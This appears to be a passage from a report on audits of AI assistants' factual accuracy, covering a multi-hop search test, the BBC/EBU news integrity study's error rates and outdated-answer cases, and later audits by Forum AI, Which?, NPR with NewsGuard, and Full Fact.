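One six-hop question asks where a book's publisher is headquartered. To identify the book, the assistant must find the head of a law institute in 2018, the university where that person studied, the university's president in 2022 and a book that the president published in 2020. Without search, Doubao said it lacked the information. With search, it answered "Beijing", but it relied on a book whose launch the president had attended, without showing that the president had written it. Many Chinese publishers are in Beijing,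 so an assistant could give the right city without completing the chain.

With only 100 questions, chance could explain some of the differences between assistants. Several of the researchers work at ByteDance, which makes Doubao. The researchers also removed questions whose answers depended on the date, so the 9.5-point gain applies to multi-hop questions about facts that do not change, not to recent news.

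### News answers graded by journalists

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, is one of the largest audits of AI assistants' answers about news. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They counted an accuracy problem as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

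| Assistant | Any significant problem (%) | Significant sourcing problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |
| All four | 45 | 31 |

Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers overall and between 18% and 22% for every assistant, so this share, rather than the 45%, is the widely applicable figure for wrong answers. Sourcing problems, which include missing links and links that do not support a claim even if the claim is true, explain nearly all of Gemini's poor result. Another 14% of answers had too little context.

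A fifth is still a high error rate for everyday questions, especially as GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's own search later answered 90% of Zhang and colleagues' news questions correctly. The assistants used an older model and also wrote longer answers, which offer more chances for error. If an answer contains ten claims and each is 98% likely to be right, there is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong.

The broadcasters' test design could have raised or lowered the error rate. Many of them normally block AI assistants from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, which gave the assistants access to more good sources than usual. But each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's reporting where possible, which may have steered it away from better pages. The journalists also worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, and may have been stricter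 than other readers.

### Why a death toll is harder than a host country

The error rate varied greatly between questions. For "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", 47% of answers had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% for "How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in?" Both questions ask for a single number, and neither needs a bridge entity. But the death toll rose for weeks, so many online reports give different figures. Any of them looks like a complete answer, as the outdated passages did in Ouyang and colleagues' experiments.

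Assistants also struggled with questions that call for judgement or detail, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?" (48%) and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" (46%). Few of the 30 questions require a chain of separate lookups, so the study is better evidence about changing facts than about multi-hop search.

### Tracing an outdated answer

The EBU study describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems. Sometimes the source was old, and sometimes the assistant misrepresented a current one. The journalists did not rate outdated information separately, so the percentages above do not distinguish it from other errors.

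In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each identified Francis as the current pope in answers to at least one broadcaster, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also included the date of Francis's death, so the error came from the model's failure to use a fact it had.

ChatGPT's error is harder to trace. For part of its answer, it cited an irrelevant Wikipedia article about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster. The search may have found no current page about the pope, or it may have found one that the model did not use. We cannot tell which from the citations, because an assistant may retrieve pages that it does not cite.

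Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. A better search would have ranked a newer page higher, but the model could also have taken the date into account. Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility, even though the White House page it cited had the correct information.

To separate these causes across thousands of answers, auditors would need a log of every query and every passage the model received. They could then check each passage for the needed fact and its date, as researchers do in controlled experiments.

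### Six months of change

The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, in which 45 journalists graded answers to 100 news questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37% by mid-2025. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and did not fall for ChatGPT or Perplexity. The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237, so the fall in accuracy problems could be due to chance.

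The two rounds also differed in ways that could hide or exaggerate progress. The first used paid versions of three of the four assistants, while the second used free versions of all four. But the organisers of the second round had to choose questions further in advance, so they probably included fewer developing stories.

Assistants also declined questions less often, with refusals falling from 3% in the first round to 0.5% in the second. The EBU study cites an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, in which non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later as chatbots adopted web search. GPT-4 Turbo behaved similarly in *CRAG*.

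Audits go out of date quickly. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters tested it, but OpenAI had switched it to GPT-5 by 16 October, five days before the study came out. The study's error rates therefore describe the products of mid-2025.

### Later audits

Chatbots also made more errors on breaking news in an audit by Forum AI. *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports factual errors on 44% of prompts about breaking news, compared with 26% of prompts about lasting topics. The error rate was 45% for prompts on Iran and war powers and 27% for prompts on the economy, prices and tariffs. Conflicting early reports may be one reason for the higher error rate on breaking news.

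Assistants also give outdated answers about personal finance. The consumer organisation Which? tested assistants on money questions and gave Gemini the highest accuracy score, 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity the lowest, 58%. ChatGPT sent someone looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Assistants can also miss errors in the question. When Laughlin asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, it gave advice without pointing out that the limit was £20,000.

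Assistants did better at rejecting propaganda. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes an August 2026 test in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on false claims from China, Iran and Russia to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. According to Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Both chatbots and summaries use a language model, so adding one to a search engine does not guarantee results as good as the chatbots'.

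The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got less encouraging results that month. Several chatbots repeated false claims about fake images and other online content, both before and after the charity published articles about those claims. A lack of correct information on the web cannot explain the errors made after publication.

Most auditors ask each question only once or a few times, so they can't easily tell a lasting error from one that would disappear the next day. For a newer audit, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

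Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive political questions. But some chatbots presented old policies or figures as current, and several applied the rules of one part of the UK to the whole country. Even an up-to-date, relevant page can lead to the second kind of error if the rule it describes does not apply where the user lives.
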